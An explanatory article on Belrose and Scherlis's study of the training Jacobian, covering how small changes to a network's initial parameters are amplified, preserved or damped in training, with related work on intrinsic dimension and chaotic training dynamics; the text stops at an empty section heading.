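# Belrose and Scherlis on the training Jacobian: how a network's final parameters depend on its initial ones

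## What the training Jacobian measures

The training Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a trained neural network's parameters would change if its random starting parameters were slightly different. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) computed the full matrix for small image classifiers and used it to find out which small differences survive training, which grow and which fade. The preprint appeared on 9 December 2024 and was revised on 11 December. Both authors gave their affiliation as EleutherAI, a research organisation that works on open AI science, and its *Staff* page lists Nora Belrose as Head of Interpretability.

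### Parameters, loss and curvature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. If it has N parameters, the network is a point in an N-dimensional parameter space. Training starts from an initialization, a point θ₀ whose coordinates are mostly random. A loss function assigns each point a number, which is high where the network does badly on the training data and low where it does well. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, picture the loss as a landscape of hills and valleys. The dataset, architecture and loss function fix this landscape, and training moves the parameters across it.

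Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Each step moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation than using the whole dataset.

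The Hessian H, the N × N matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the slope changes from place to place. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The landscape bends upward where the curvature is positive, as in a valley, and downward where it is negative, as on a ridge. Where the curvature is zero, the slope is constant but not necessarily zero.

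A Jacobian is a matrix of first derivatives. For a function that takes N numbers and returns N numbers, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The singular value decomposition of this matrix consists of N perpendicular input directions vᵢ (the right singular vectors), N perpendicular output directions uᵢ (the left singular vectors) and N non-negative factors σᵢ (the singular values). An input change of length one along vᵢ produces an output change of length σᵢ along uᵢ.

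### Earlier signs that training needs few dimensions

Belrose and Scherlis studied the training Jacobian because several earlier results had suggested that training is in some sense low-dimensional, meaning that it seems to need or use far fewer directions than parameter space has. The best known of these results comes from Li and colleagues, who begin with a toy problem of 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution and still have a solution, so the problem's intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

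Nobody can do this subtraction for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimated the answer by experiment. They froze a random initialization, drew a random subspace of d dimensions through it, and trained only within that subspace. Then they raised d until solutions appeared, counting a network as a solution if it reached 90% of the performance of one trained without restriction.

The threshold was about 750 dimensions for a fully connected network with 199,210 parameters trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For LeNet, a small convolutional network with 44,426 parameters, it was 290. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the threshold was 9,000 for a fully connected network and 2,900 for a version of LeNet. Across twenty fully connected networks, the parameter count varied by a factor of 24.1 but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every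 added parameter made the solutions more redundant. When Li and colleagues shuffled the MNIST labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them, the threshold rose to 190,000.

Belrose and Scherlis summarize this by saying that restriction to a random subspace has minimal impact on performance, which is a generous reading of a 90% threshold. Li and colleagues also tried to measure the dimension needed to fully match the unrestricted network, and found that it varied widely and could be close to the full parameter count.

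*Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) extended the idea by extracting the subspace from the course of an earlier training run instead of drawing it at random. It reports cutting the dimension by another factor of ten, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training. According to *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), Li and colleagues' line of work also helped motivate LoRA, a popular method that adapts a large language model by training small add-on matrices. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). By training only 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, they brought a language model of 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had already been pretrained, so the 13 numbers adjusted abilities that were largely in place.

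All these experiments probe the set of solutions. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, make this explicit by defining intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the solution set with probability one. Taken literally, this definition gives every bounded set the full dimension of the space, so they also propose versions with some tolerance. A low intrinsic dimension means solutions are plentiful enough for a random low-dimensional plane to hit one. It does not show which directions ordinary, unrestricted training uses.

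Other evidence was more directly relevant to that second question. Belrose and Scherlis cite findings that the parameters of wide networks stay near their initial values, that the total change in a weight matrix is roughly low-rank, and, more disputed, that gradients lie mostly in a few directions of high curvature. They conclude that different definitions of the "dimensionality" of training can give different answers, and they propose a new definition.

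### From a starting point to a trained network

Their definition treats the whole of training as a single function f, which takes an initialization and returns the trained parameters. For this to work, every other source of randomness has to stay fixed, above all the order in which the batches arrive. The final parameters then depend on the initial ones alone. For a starting point θ close to θ₀, the trained network is approximately

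f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + J(θ₀)(θ − θ₀)

where J(θ₀) is the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. In words: start from the network that θ₀ would have become, and add the initial difference after J has stretched, shrunk or turned it.

Training every starting point in a small ball of radius ε around θ₀ turns the ball into an ellipsoid centred on f(θ₀). The ellipsoid's axes lie along the left singular vectors of J, and the half-length of each axis is ε times the matching singular value. Training moves neighbouring networks apart in directions where the singular value is above one, and closer together where it is below one.

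One could also change the initialization slightly and train again. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers in *The Butterfly Effect*, keeping all the training noise identical between the two runs. A tiny change to a single initial weight was enough to make the runs end in different loss basins, with higher loss on the straight line between them. Each experiment shows the true effect of one change, however large. The Jacobian covers all N directions at once, but only around one initialization and for changes small enough that the linear approximation holds.

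The matrix has a simple form for plain gradient descent. Step t computes

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇Lₜ(θₜ₋₁)

where Lₜ is the loss on that step's batch. Suppose the parameters before the step are off by a small amount δ. The gradient is then off by Hₜδ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of Lₜ at that point, and so after the step the parameters are off by δ − ηHₜδ, which is (I − ηHₜ)δ. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The next step multiplies the result by its own factor, and after k steps

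J = (I − ηHₖ) ⋯ (I − ηH₂)(I − ηH₁).

Kwok and colleagues derive the same product in an appendix. Each factor multiplies a difference along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. With zero curvature, the difference stays the same. Positive curvature below 2/η shrinks it. Negative curvature enlarges it, and so does positive curvature above 2/η, where each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. One cannot simply multiply these numbers over a whole run, because the Hessian changes from step to step and its eigenvectors rotate.

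The main networks in the preprint did not use plain gradient descent. They used SGD with momentum, in which the parameters have a velocity that carries over from one step to the next, and then the parameters alone no longer determine what happens next. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, show the standard remedy, which is to enlarge the state so that it holds both parameters and velocities. In one common form of momentum, with decay rate μ, a difference δ in the parameters and a difference ν in the velocity become

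ν′ = μν − ηHₜδ and δ′ = δ + ν′.

The chain rule again gives a product of matrices, one per step, each now of size 2N × 2N. The training Jacobian is the N × N block of that product that links initial parameters to final parameters. A direction in which the curvature stays at zero still has a factor of exactly one, because a difference in parameters along it never causes a difference in velocity.

Differentiating through training predates Belrose and Scherlis's 2024 work. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) describes how to run SGD with momentum backwards to obtain the gradient of, for example, the validation loss with respect to the initial weights. For a network with N parameters, that gradient has N entries, while the full Jacobian has N². Belrose and Scherlis computed the Jacobian by forward-mode differentiation, which in effect tracks N separate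 small changes to the initial parameters through training. The memory required grows with the square of the number of parameters, though not with the number of training steps, which is why their networks are small.

### A landscape with constant curvature

Belrose and Scherlis build intuition with a landscape simple enough to solve exactly, L(θ) = ½θᵀHθ, where the curvature is the same everywhere. They also let the learning rate shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows, so that the steps merge into a continuous slide downhill:

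dθ/dt = −Hθ.

The solution at time t is θ(t) = exp(−Ht)θ₀, so the training Jacobian is J = exp(−Ht). (The preprint's formula for the Jacobian also includes θ₀, which is a notational slip.) The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of H and turns each curvature λ into a factor exp(−λt). This factor is the limit of the product above, (1 − ηλ)ᵏ with ηk = t, as the step size η approaches zero.

This example uses three parameters with curvatures 1, 0 and −0.5, and training stops at t = 5. The table also gives the result of 500 ordinary steps with a learning rate of 0.01, which cover the same training time.

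| Curvature | Singular value, exp(−5λ) | Same, from 500 steps | Half-axis from a ball of radius 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0000067 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 0.012 |

Training has nearly erased the initial difference in the first direction, kept it in the second and enlarged it twelvefold in the third. A nudge with equal parts in all three directions ends up within five degrees of the third axis. This may partly explain why an arbitrary nudge can separate two real training runs even if training preserves most directions, since the few that grow dominate the outcome.

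The model is unrealistic along the third direction, where the loss falls without limit and the parameter goes to infinity if training continues. In a real network, negative curvature can only be temporary along the training path. If all the curvatures are positive, there is a single minimum, every starting point converges to it, and J tends to the zero matrix, so the final parameters no longer depend on the initial ones.

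### Counting the dimensions of training

Belrose and Scherlis propose measuring the dimension of training by rank(J − I). Multiplying an initial difference by J − I gives the change that training makes to that difference, and the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. In the example, J − I has diagonal entries −0.993, 0 and 11.2, so its rank is 2 and training happens in two of the three dimensions. For the constant-curvature model, rank(J − I) equals the rank of H. J has the advantage of being a single matrix for the whole run, whereas the Hessian of a real network changes at every step.

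At least in the constant-curvature model, the subspace along which the small ball keeps its radius has dimension N − rank(J − I). One sentence in the preprint mistakenly gives this dimension as rank(J − I). In a real network, curvatures are rarely exactly zero and computers round, so a measured J − I will nearly always have full rank. One can instead count the singular values of J that are close to one, but this requires choosing a threshold for how close.

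Training leaves a difference in initial parameters along vᵢ unchanged if the singular value is one and the output direction uᵢ is the same as the input direction vᵢ, since then Jvᵢ = vᵢ. Even a singular value of exactly one is not enough by itself, because singular values measure only how lengths change. For example, a 90-degree rotation in a plane has two singular values of one, but it sends every vector in the plane to a perpendicular one, and J − I has full rank there. Gradient descent could in principle produce some rotation, because a product of symmetric factors like those above need not be symmetric.

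J can equal I even when training moves the parameters a long way. Suppose training moved every starting point by the same vector c, so that f(θ) = θ + c. Two networks that began a small distance apart would end the same distance apart, so J would equal I however long c was. A constant slope has this effect. If we add a term bθ to the loss along a direction of zero curvature, the parameter moves a distance of |b|t in time t, while the singular value stays at one. The Jacobian compares neighbouring runs with each other, so it doesn't measure how far any of them moved. Measuring that requires comparing f(θ₀) with θ₀ along each direction, which Belrose and Scherlis also did.

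## Chaotic, bulk and stable directions in a small network

Belrose and Scherlis needed a network small enough for the full training Jacobian to fit in memory. They chose one with a single hidden layer of 64 units and trained it on UCI digits, a collection of 1,797 handwritten digits in images of 8 × 8 pixels. The network takes in 64 pixel values and returns ten scores, one per digit. Every hidden unit and every output has 64 incoming weights and a bias, which is an added constant, so the number of parameters is

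(64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 10 + 10) = 4,160 + 650 = 4,810.

They trained with SGD and momentum for 25 epochs, or passes through the training data, which brought the training loss close to zero.

Belrose and Scherlis computed the training Jacobian using forward-mode differentiation in JAX, a library that can differentiate whole programs. The matrix has about 23 million entries, or 93 megabytes at four bytes per entry. They also mention computing it piece by piece from a stored record of the training run. The memory this requires grows only linearly with the number of parameters, but it also grows linearly with the number of training steps.

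### Three parts of the spectrum

Belrose and Scherlis found that roughly 500 of the training Jacobian's singular values were above one, some by orders of magnitude. They call the span of the corresponding singular vectors the chaotic subspace. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to one, and these correspond to the bulk, which makes up 62% of parameter space. About 750 were below one, and their singular vectors span the stable subspace.

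These counts add up to 4,250, so about 560 directions lie in the gradual transitions on either side of the bulk. A later figure caption in the preprint gives about 750 chaotic and 1,000 stable directions, which leaves 3,060 for the bulk. The two sets of numbers are compatible if the caption's outer groups include most of the transitional directions. The groups have no sharp boundaries, so no important conclusion should depend on exactly where one draws them.

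In the bulk, the left and right singular vectors were nearly identical, so training barely rotates a small change along a bulk direction, and the change also keeps its size. In the chaotic part, the matching vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.6, or an angle of less than about 53 degrees. Two random directions in 4,810 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in absolute value. So training enlarges a change along a chaotic direction and turns it somewhat, but much of the result still points along the original direction.

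Belrose and Scherlis attribute the amplification to the loss being nonconvex, which means its curvature is negative in some places. Because of the factor 1 − ηλ, a step of plain gradient descent can lengthen a difference only where the curvature λ is negative or above 2/η. This is also true of many steps in a row, even if the directions of curvature rotate between them, so a singular value above one requires negative curvature or steps that overshoot.

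Momentum weakens this guarantee. With a decay rate of 0.9 and ηλ = 3, training is stable in the long run, but the first step doubles a difference and reverses its sign before later steps shrink it. Nonconvexity is still probably why some singular values were orders of magnitude above one in a run that reached near-zero loss, but the preprint doesn't separate its effect from that of overshooting.

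A one-parameter example shows how amplification and damping can follow each other in one run. It comes from Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, who use it for a different purpose. The loss is

V(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2,

which has minima at −1 and 1 and a ridge between them at 0. Suppose w starts at 0.01 and slides downhill in very small steps. At training time 3 it has reached about 0.2, and the derivative of its position with respect to its starting point is 19. By time 10 it has settled at 1, and the derivative has fallen to 0.002. The ridge pushed neighbouring runs apart and the valley then pulled them back together. In a real network, a direction is chaotic if the damping has not cancelled the amplification by the time training stops.

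The same example shows how a derivative can be misleading. A run that starts at −0.01 ends at −1. The derivative at time 10 predicts that the two runs will end 0.00004 apart, but they end 2 apart because the ridge lies between their starting points.

### How far the linear approximation holds

To find out how large a change the training Jacobian can handle, Belrose and Scherlis moved the initialization a distance s along a right singular vector vᵢ, trained again with everything else fixed, and recorded how the final parameters changed:

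δ = f(θ₀ + svᵢ) − f(θ₀).

If training were perfectly linear, δ would have a component of sσᵢ along the left singular vector uᵢ and none in any other direction. Belrose and Scherlis repeated the test for values of s from 0.001 to 1,000.

For a representative bulk direction, the response matched the prediction almost perfectly over the whole range, and the sideways component stayed small even for large s. Under one common rule, which gives each weight a variance of one divided by the number of inputs, the vector of all this network's initial parameters would have a length of about 8.6. One can apparently move the starting point by 1,000, more than a hundred times that length, and get the same solution, displaced by the same amount. This is plausible because bulk directions have very little influence on the network's output for the training images.

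For the direction with the largest singular value, by contrast, the sideways component grew quickly as s rose from 0.001 to 0.1, and above 1 it was larger than the component along u₁. The linear prediction therefore fails for this direction somewhere between 0.1 and 1. The preprint plots only these two cases, so it is unclear how the linear range varies across the other chaotic directions.

### A single changed weight

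Kwok and colleagues found that changing one initial weight can send training to a different solution, which seems to conflict with a Jacobian that leaves most directions unchanged. Their main experiments used ResNet-20, a convolutional network with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps of SGD. The batch size was 128, the peak learning rate was 0.1, and test accuracy reached 89%. Two unperturbed copies finished training identical, so any difference between a pair of runs came from the perturbation.

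They perturbed one copy in each pair, either by adding Gaussian noise to its weights or by moving the weights along the gradient of an extra batch. At initialization, a batch perturbation 0.01% as long as the initial weight vector was enough to create a loss barrier, a rise in loss on the straight line between the two final networks. Gaussian perturbations also produced high barriers, although the networks were less sensitive to them. Reordering the hidden units to align the two networks didn't remove the barriers, so the two runs probably hadn't found the same solution with its units in a different order.

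The same perturbations did much less damage when applied only 125 steps, or 0.5% of the way, into training. After the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% of the initialization's length produced a barrier.

ResNet-20 could still have a bulk despite these results. If the digits network's initial parameters are perturbed by a random vector of length one, on average about 10% (500/4,810) of its squared length lies in the 500 chaotic directions and 62% in the 3,000 bulk directions. If training enlarges each chaotic component tenfold and leaves the bulk components alone, the chaotic part of the squared distance grows to 10.4 while the bulk part stays at 0.62. The runs end more than three times as far apart as they began, almost entirely because of the chaotic directions. With hundredfold amplification, the bulk's share would be too small to notice.

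Changing a single weight does not isolate the bulk any better. The chaotic share of such a change also averages 500/4,810 across all 4,810 weights, though it can be much higher or lower for a particular weight. Kwok and colleagues conclude that early instability does not depend on direction, but both of their perturbation types would normally have some component in a chaotic subspace. To test whether the bulk of ResNet-20 is inert, one would have to find its bulk directions and perturb the network only along them. Its full Jacobian would have about a trillion entries.

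The two studies differ on how useful a linear approximation is. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance curves for different perturbation sizes in ResNet-20 were nearly indistinguishable, whereas under a linear response, a perturbation ten times as large would leave the final networks ten times as far apart. The distances also did not grow exponentially over training, although they could in a simple linearized model. In the digits network, the linear prediction for the top direction fails at roughly 1% to 12% of the initialization's estimated length, while in ResNet-20 the response is already not proportional to the perturbation at 0.01%. The training Jacobian of ResNet-20 may still have a large bulk, but along amplified directions it would predict the outcome of only extremely small changes.

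*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) maps which starting points lead to which outcomes in minimal networks and in VGG-12, a deeper image classifier. Where the boundaries between outcomes are fractal, even very precise knowledge of the starting point may not be enough to predict where training will end.

### Growth rates during training

Physicists usually describe sensitivity to starting conditions with a Lyapunov exponent, the average growth per step in the logarithm of a small difference. A positive exponent usually indicates chaos. If training takes k steps, ln(σᵢ)/k is a finite-time version of this exponent for the direction with singular value σᵢ, and it is practically zero throughout the bulk. The label "chaotic" is used loosely for singular values above one, because a value of 100 after 1,000 steps corresponds to an exponent of only 0.0046,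 and the growth may not have been steady.

The learning rate strongly affects such exponents. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained an 83-parameter network to classify iris flowers, using the full dataset at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01, neighbouring runs drifted apart slowly and irregularly, without exponential growth. With a learning rate of 1, many separated exponentially at first, with an average exponent of about 0.33, or 39% growth per step. That average excludes the roughly 10% of initializations without clear exponential growth, so it somewhat overstates the typical rate.

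Danovski and colleagues also perturbed the network after 4,000 steps at the low learning rate. The distances between runs then mostly stayed constant or shrank slowly, so they suggested that the Jacobian near the end of training might have many eigenvalues equal to one and only a few below one. This closely resembles the bulk, though they inferred it from the distances without computing the Jacobian. It also concerns the last stage of training, while Belrose and Scherlis's Jacobian covers the whole run.

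Jiménez-González and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST with a hidden layer of 64 units. Exponential separation was absent at low learning rates and became common between 1 and 10. At a learning rate of 10, the average exponent was about 0.68, so differences nearly doubled at each step, typically for about 30 steps. The network reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, where almost every initialization showed exponential separation. They argue that transient chaos helps the network search for solutions. But the learning rate also sets how far the parameters move per step, so this result doesn't establish that chaos itself speeds up learning.

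Sensitivity often falls during training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early chaotic phase followed by a non-chaotic one, consistent with the ResNet-20 results. Theory also gives a reason to expect some damping at the end of training. According to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a regular global minimum is locally stable under SGD if its Lyapunov exponent is negative, but not if the exponent is positive.

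Language models don't always follow this timetable. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 76.8 million parameters for 5,000 steps and perturbed its weights at various points by a relative size of about 0.00001. After a perturbation at step 2,000, the two copies disagreed on about 27% of their top next-token predictions 1,000 steps later. After one at step 4,000, they disagreed on only 1% to 1.5%. The average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 nats, so the split would not have been visible in the loss curve. Sensitivity peaked at step 2,000 in this run, well after the start, and at other points in runs with other random seeds.

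### From 4,810 parameters to 61,706

Belrose and Scherlis also tried one larger network, LeNet-5, which has two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They replaced its original sigmoid activations with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and trained it on MNIST for three epochs with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Most of the singular values were again very close to one. A bulk can therefore appear with a different architecture, dataset and optimizer, but because all three changed at once, we can't tell from this run how each affects the bulk's size.

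LeNet-5 has 61,706 parameters, about thirteen times as many as the digits network, so its training Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries. The singular value routines in standard machine learning frameworks crashed because that number exceeds the maximum value of a signed 32-bit integer. Belrose and Scherlis switched to a NumPy routine that uses 64-bit indexing and runs on CPUs. Computing the singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days. The number of operations grows with about the cube of the number of parameters, so the decomposition needs roughly 2,100 times as many as it does for the digits network.

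Belrose and Scherlis did not obtain LeNet-5's singular vectors in time for the preprint, so it is unknown whether the left and right vectors match in the bulk.

For larger networks, Belrose and Scherlis suggest randomized linear algebra, which probes a matrix by multiplying it with random vectors. Each product requires tracking one small change in the initial parameters through a training run. This may reduce computation only modestly. In the digits network, about 1,800 directions lie outside the bulk, so a good approximation of J − I would need at least about that many products, compared with 4,810 for the whole matrix.

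Other researchers have worked at larger scales by computing much less than the full matrix. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) differentiates a single chosen output of training, such as a model's loss, with respect to many settings at once. It also introduces metasmoothness, a check that uses three training runs to test whether the output changes smoothly enough for such gradients to be useful. Liu and colleagues worked with networks of up to 1.485 billion parameters by following one random direction through a single step at each checkpoint. Neither method can count the directions that pass through training unchanged. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the three-part spectrum, and no full training Jacobian for a network larger than LeNet-5.

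## Why training leaves the bulk alone

A singular value of one doesn't show whether training moved the parameters, so Belrose and Scherlis also measured the distance between the initial and final parameters. This distance was small along the bulk compared with the chaotic and stable subspaces. So the loss had little slope along the bulk, on average, as well as little curvature.

### Perturbing the trained network

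The likeliest reason for such flatness is that the network's predictions hardly depend on the bulk. To test this, Belrose and Scherlis took the trained weights θ, moved them one unit along a singular vector uᵢ, and computed the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions:

E[D_KL(g(x; θ) ‖ g(x; θ + uᵢ))]

Here g(x; θ) is the list of ten probabilities that the network assigns to image x, and the average runs over a set of images. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. (The preprint calls uᵢ a right singular vector here, although it uses the same symbol elsewhere for the left ones. In the bulk the two are nearly the same.)

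On held-out digits, moving the parameters along a bulk direction had virtually no effect on the network's predictions, while chaotic and stable directions had a noticeable effect. On white noise, which is far from the training distribution, bulk directions affected the predictions about as much as the others did. On digits with inverted colours, also far from the training distribution, they no longer had dramatically less effect than the others. Bulk directions can therefore change the network's output, but they barely do so on ordinary digits.

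### Influence before training

These tests used a trained network, so they can't show whether the bulk was inert from the start or became so during training. Belrose and Scherlis therefore computed the parameter-function Jacobian of a randomly initialized network. This matrix contains the derivatives of the network's log-probabilities on a whole dataset with respect to its parameters. If a singular value is near zero, a small change to the parameters along the corresponding direction leaves every prediction on that dataset almost unchanged.

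The singular values dropped sharply before the last 597 on the digits test set and before the last 65 on white noise. The weakest directions for digits overlapped strongly with the bulk of the training Jacobian, while those for white noise overlapped with it no more than a random subspace would. Much of the bulk can thus be identified before training from how the network responds to digits.

The nullspace is still far too small to be the whole explanation. Its 597 directions could account for only a fifth of a bulk of 3,000, so about 2,400 bulk directions measurably affect the untrained network's predictions.

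### Counting the inert directions

The architecture accounts for the number 65, although Belrose and Scherlis do not make this calculation. The network turns its ten output scores into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all ten does not change the probabilities. Adding the same number to the weights from one hidden unit to all ten outputs has this effect, which gives one independent direction for each of the 64 hidden units. Adding the same number to all ten output biases gives one more. Moving the parameters along these 65 directions does not change the network's probabilities for any image, including noise.

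The exact match also suggests that the hidden units were not ReLUs. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, which would add 64 more null directions.

Some pixels in the digits are always blank, which adds more inert directions. If a pixel is zero in every image, its 64 weights into the hidden layer have no effect. KEEL's *Optical Recognition of Handwritten Digits data set* lists each pixel's range, on a scale from 0 to 16, over the full collection of 5,620 images. Two pixels are always 0, and four others never exceed 2. The preprint's 1,797 images are only the test portion of this collection, according to scikit-learn's *load_digits*, so more pixels could be blank in them. Georgia Tech's *Dimensionality Reduction*, a teaching page, reports that the covariance matrix of those 1,797 images has rank 61, so the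 images don't vary along three of the 64 dimensions of pixel space. Two of these are the pixels that are always 0, and the third is probably one of the four nearly blank pixels.

These counts explain 257 of the 597 null directions:

3 × 64 + 65 = 257.

Most of the remaining 340 may come from pixels that are almost always blank. Five more eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are below 0.01, compared with 179 for the largest. A pixel with the value 1 in one image and 0 in all the others would have a variance of about 0.0006, so some of these five directions probably reflect only a handful of images. They could easily be blank in the held-out images on which Belrose and Scherlis computed the matrix. Counting all eight gives

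8 × 64 + 65 = 577,

or 97% of the 597. The first calculation follows from the data and the architecture, but the second is more speculative. The next eigenvalue is 0.015, so there is no clear gap after the fifth, and rescaling each pixel separately before training would change the sizes.

Moving the initialization along any of the 257 directions changes no prediction on the training images, so every gradient in the run stays the same. The final parameters then shift by exactly the same amount as the initial ones, however large, unless something like weight decay acts on the weights directly. In exact arithmetic, rank(J − I) is therefore at most 4,810 − 257 = 4,553. If the bulk direction that Belrose and Scherlis tested happened to be one of the 257, its nearly perfect linear response would have been guaranteed.

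Blank pixels also help explain the results on unusual images. Inverting a digit turns a blank pixel fully bright, and white noise gives it a random value. Either way, weights that had no effect on ordinary digits now contribute to the input of every hidden unit. Training never adjusted these weights, so they still have their random initial values.

### The other 2,400 directions

A direction doesn't need to be completely inert to belong to the bulk. Suppose a direction has singular value s in the parameter-function Jacobian for n images. At initialization, the ten probabilities are all near 1/10, and the main part of the Hessian (the Gauss-Newton part, which ignores the curvature of the network function itself) gives this direction a curvature of about

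λ ≈ s²/(10n).

Because s is squared, a direction with a hundredth of the strongest direction's influence has a ten-thousandth of the strongest direction's curvature. In the constant-curvature model, a direction's singular value in the training Jacobian is exp(−λt). If λt is 50 for the strongest direction, training erases initial differences along it. For the weaker direction, λt is 0.005 and the singular value is 0.995, so it would look like part of the bulk even though it isn't in the nullspace.

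There may be many such weak directions because the network has 64 hidden units but only ten outputs. If the hidden units responded linearly, the network would reduce to a 10 × 64 matrix and ten constants. Of these 650 numbers, 65 would cancel in the softmax, so only 585 combinations of parameters would matter and 4,225 directions would have no effect on the output. The hidden units are actually nonlinear, so those directions have some effect, but it could be small while the units operate in a nearly linear range. A bulk of 3,000 would fall between the 597 directions that are almost null at initialization and the 4,225 of the linear case. This is only a plausibility argument, and the architecture can't be the whole cause, because the same architecture trained on white noise has almost no bulk.

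### Different seeds, labels and images

Belrose and Scherlis compared the bulks of different training runs to find out what the bulk depends on. They measured similarity using principal angles. The first principal angle between two k-dimensional subspaces is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are k angles. The mean of their cosines is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because the bulk has no sharp boundary, they ranked singular vectors by how close their singular values were to one and compared the subspaces spanned by the top k, for many values of k.

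Large subspaces overlap a lot even by chance. Any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,810-dimensional space share at least 1,190 dimensions, and for random ones the average squared cosine is 3,000/4,810, or 0.62. Belrose and Scherlis therefore compared each score with that of a random subspace. Two runs had much more similar bulks than chance would produce, both when they started from independent initializations and when they shared an initialization but one trained on randomly shuffled labels. In the preprint's introduction, Belrose and Scherlis also say that the bulk depends only weakly on the loss function, but they report no experiment that varies the loss.

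The overlap between seeds could arise even if the networks learn different features, because some directions in the bulk don't depend on what each hidden unit does. Unit 12 may have different roles in two networks, but the weights from a blank pixel to all 64 hidden units form the same subspace in both. So do the 65 directions that shift all the outputs equally. The same would be true of the weights that connect a faint pattern in the pixels to all the hidden units.

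Replacing the training images with white noise had a much larger effect, leaving very few singular values of the training Jacobian close to one. Belrose's explanation is that memorizing noise compresses parameter space more than learning real digits does.

Memorization alone does not seem to explain the result on noise. A network trained on real digits with shuffled labels also has to memorize, yet its bulk still overlapped strongly with that of a normal run. Memorization also cannot explain why the nullspace was already much smaller on noise than on digits before training. Uniform noise varies equally in every pixel, so it has no blank pixels or faint patterns, and weights that are inactive on digits are active on noise from the start.

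Still, that difference accounts for only about 530 directions, while the bulk that disappears has about 3,000. Memorization may well explain much of the rest, since fitting noise probably requires the network to use more of its nonlinear capacity. The shuffled-label result doesn't rule this out, because the overlap score compares the k directions with singular values closest to one, regardless of how close they are. The score could therefore stay high even if fewer values were near one. Training on noise with the same covariance as the digits could separate the two explanations, since it would keep the faint directions but remove the shapes.

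The overlap score depends only weakly on the labels, whereas intrinsic dimension rose steeply when Li and colleagues shuffled the MNIST labels. The two studies used different networks and datasets, but they also measured different things. Intrinsic dimension reflects how hard it is to find a solution within a random subspace, while the overlap score reflects which directions training ignores, and the images seem largely to determine those directions.

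### Training inside a subspace

If the bulk is irrelevant to learning, a network that can move only within it should fail to learn. Belrose and Scherlis tested this with Li and colleagues' method, but took the subspaces from the training Jacobian instead of drawing them at random. They wrote the parameters as

θₜ = θ₀ + Pzₜ,

where the columns of P span the chosen subspace. SGD adjusts only z, which starts at zero. Its gradient, Pᵀ∇L, is the part of the ordinary gradient that lies in the subspace.

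Training worked when restricted to about 300 of the most stable directions, or to about 1,000 of the most chaotic. When the subspace was built up from the directions whose singular values were closest to one, training worked only once the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions. The bulk has only about 3,000, so that subspace also contained about 1,000 directions from outside the bulk. Training restricted to the directions outside the bulk performed essentially as well as unrestricted training.

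The failure to learn in the bulk is surprising, because Li and colleagues' much larger networks could usually learn in random subspaces of 3,000 dimensions or fewer. In the digits network's parameter space, a random subspace of 3,000 dimensions would contain, on average, 62% of the squared length of any useful direction. The bulk is the same size but contains very little of the gradient, so which directions a subspace contains matters more than its size.

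The exact thresholds are somewhat uncertain. Every restricted run used the original training settings, and Belrose and Scherlis note that longer training might let them converge further. The 1,000 chaotic directions also outnumber the 500 or so singular values clearly above one, so they must include some from the transition or the bulk. In a separate comparison, however, about 750 chaotic directions were enough to avoid significantly harming the final test loss, as were about 1,000 stable ones.

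The experiment helps explain training but doesn't make it more efficient, because finding the subspaces requires first completing a training run and computing its full Jacobian. That takes far more compute than training the network normally. Because bulks overlap across seeds, one run's subspaces might be useful for another, but someone would still have to compute the first Jacobian.

### Two subspaces called the bulk

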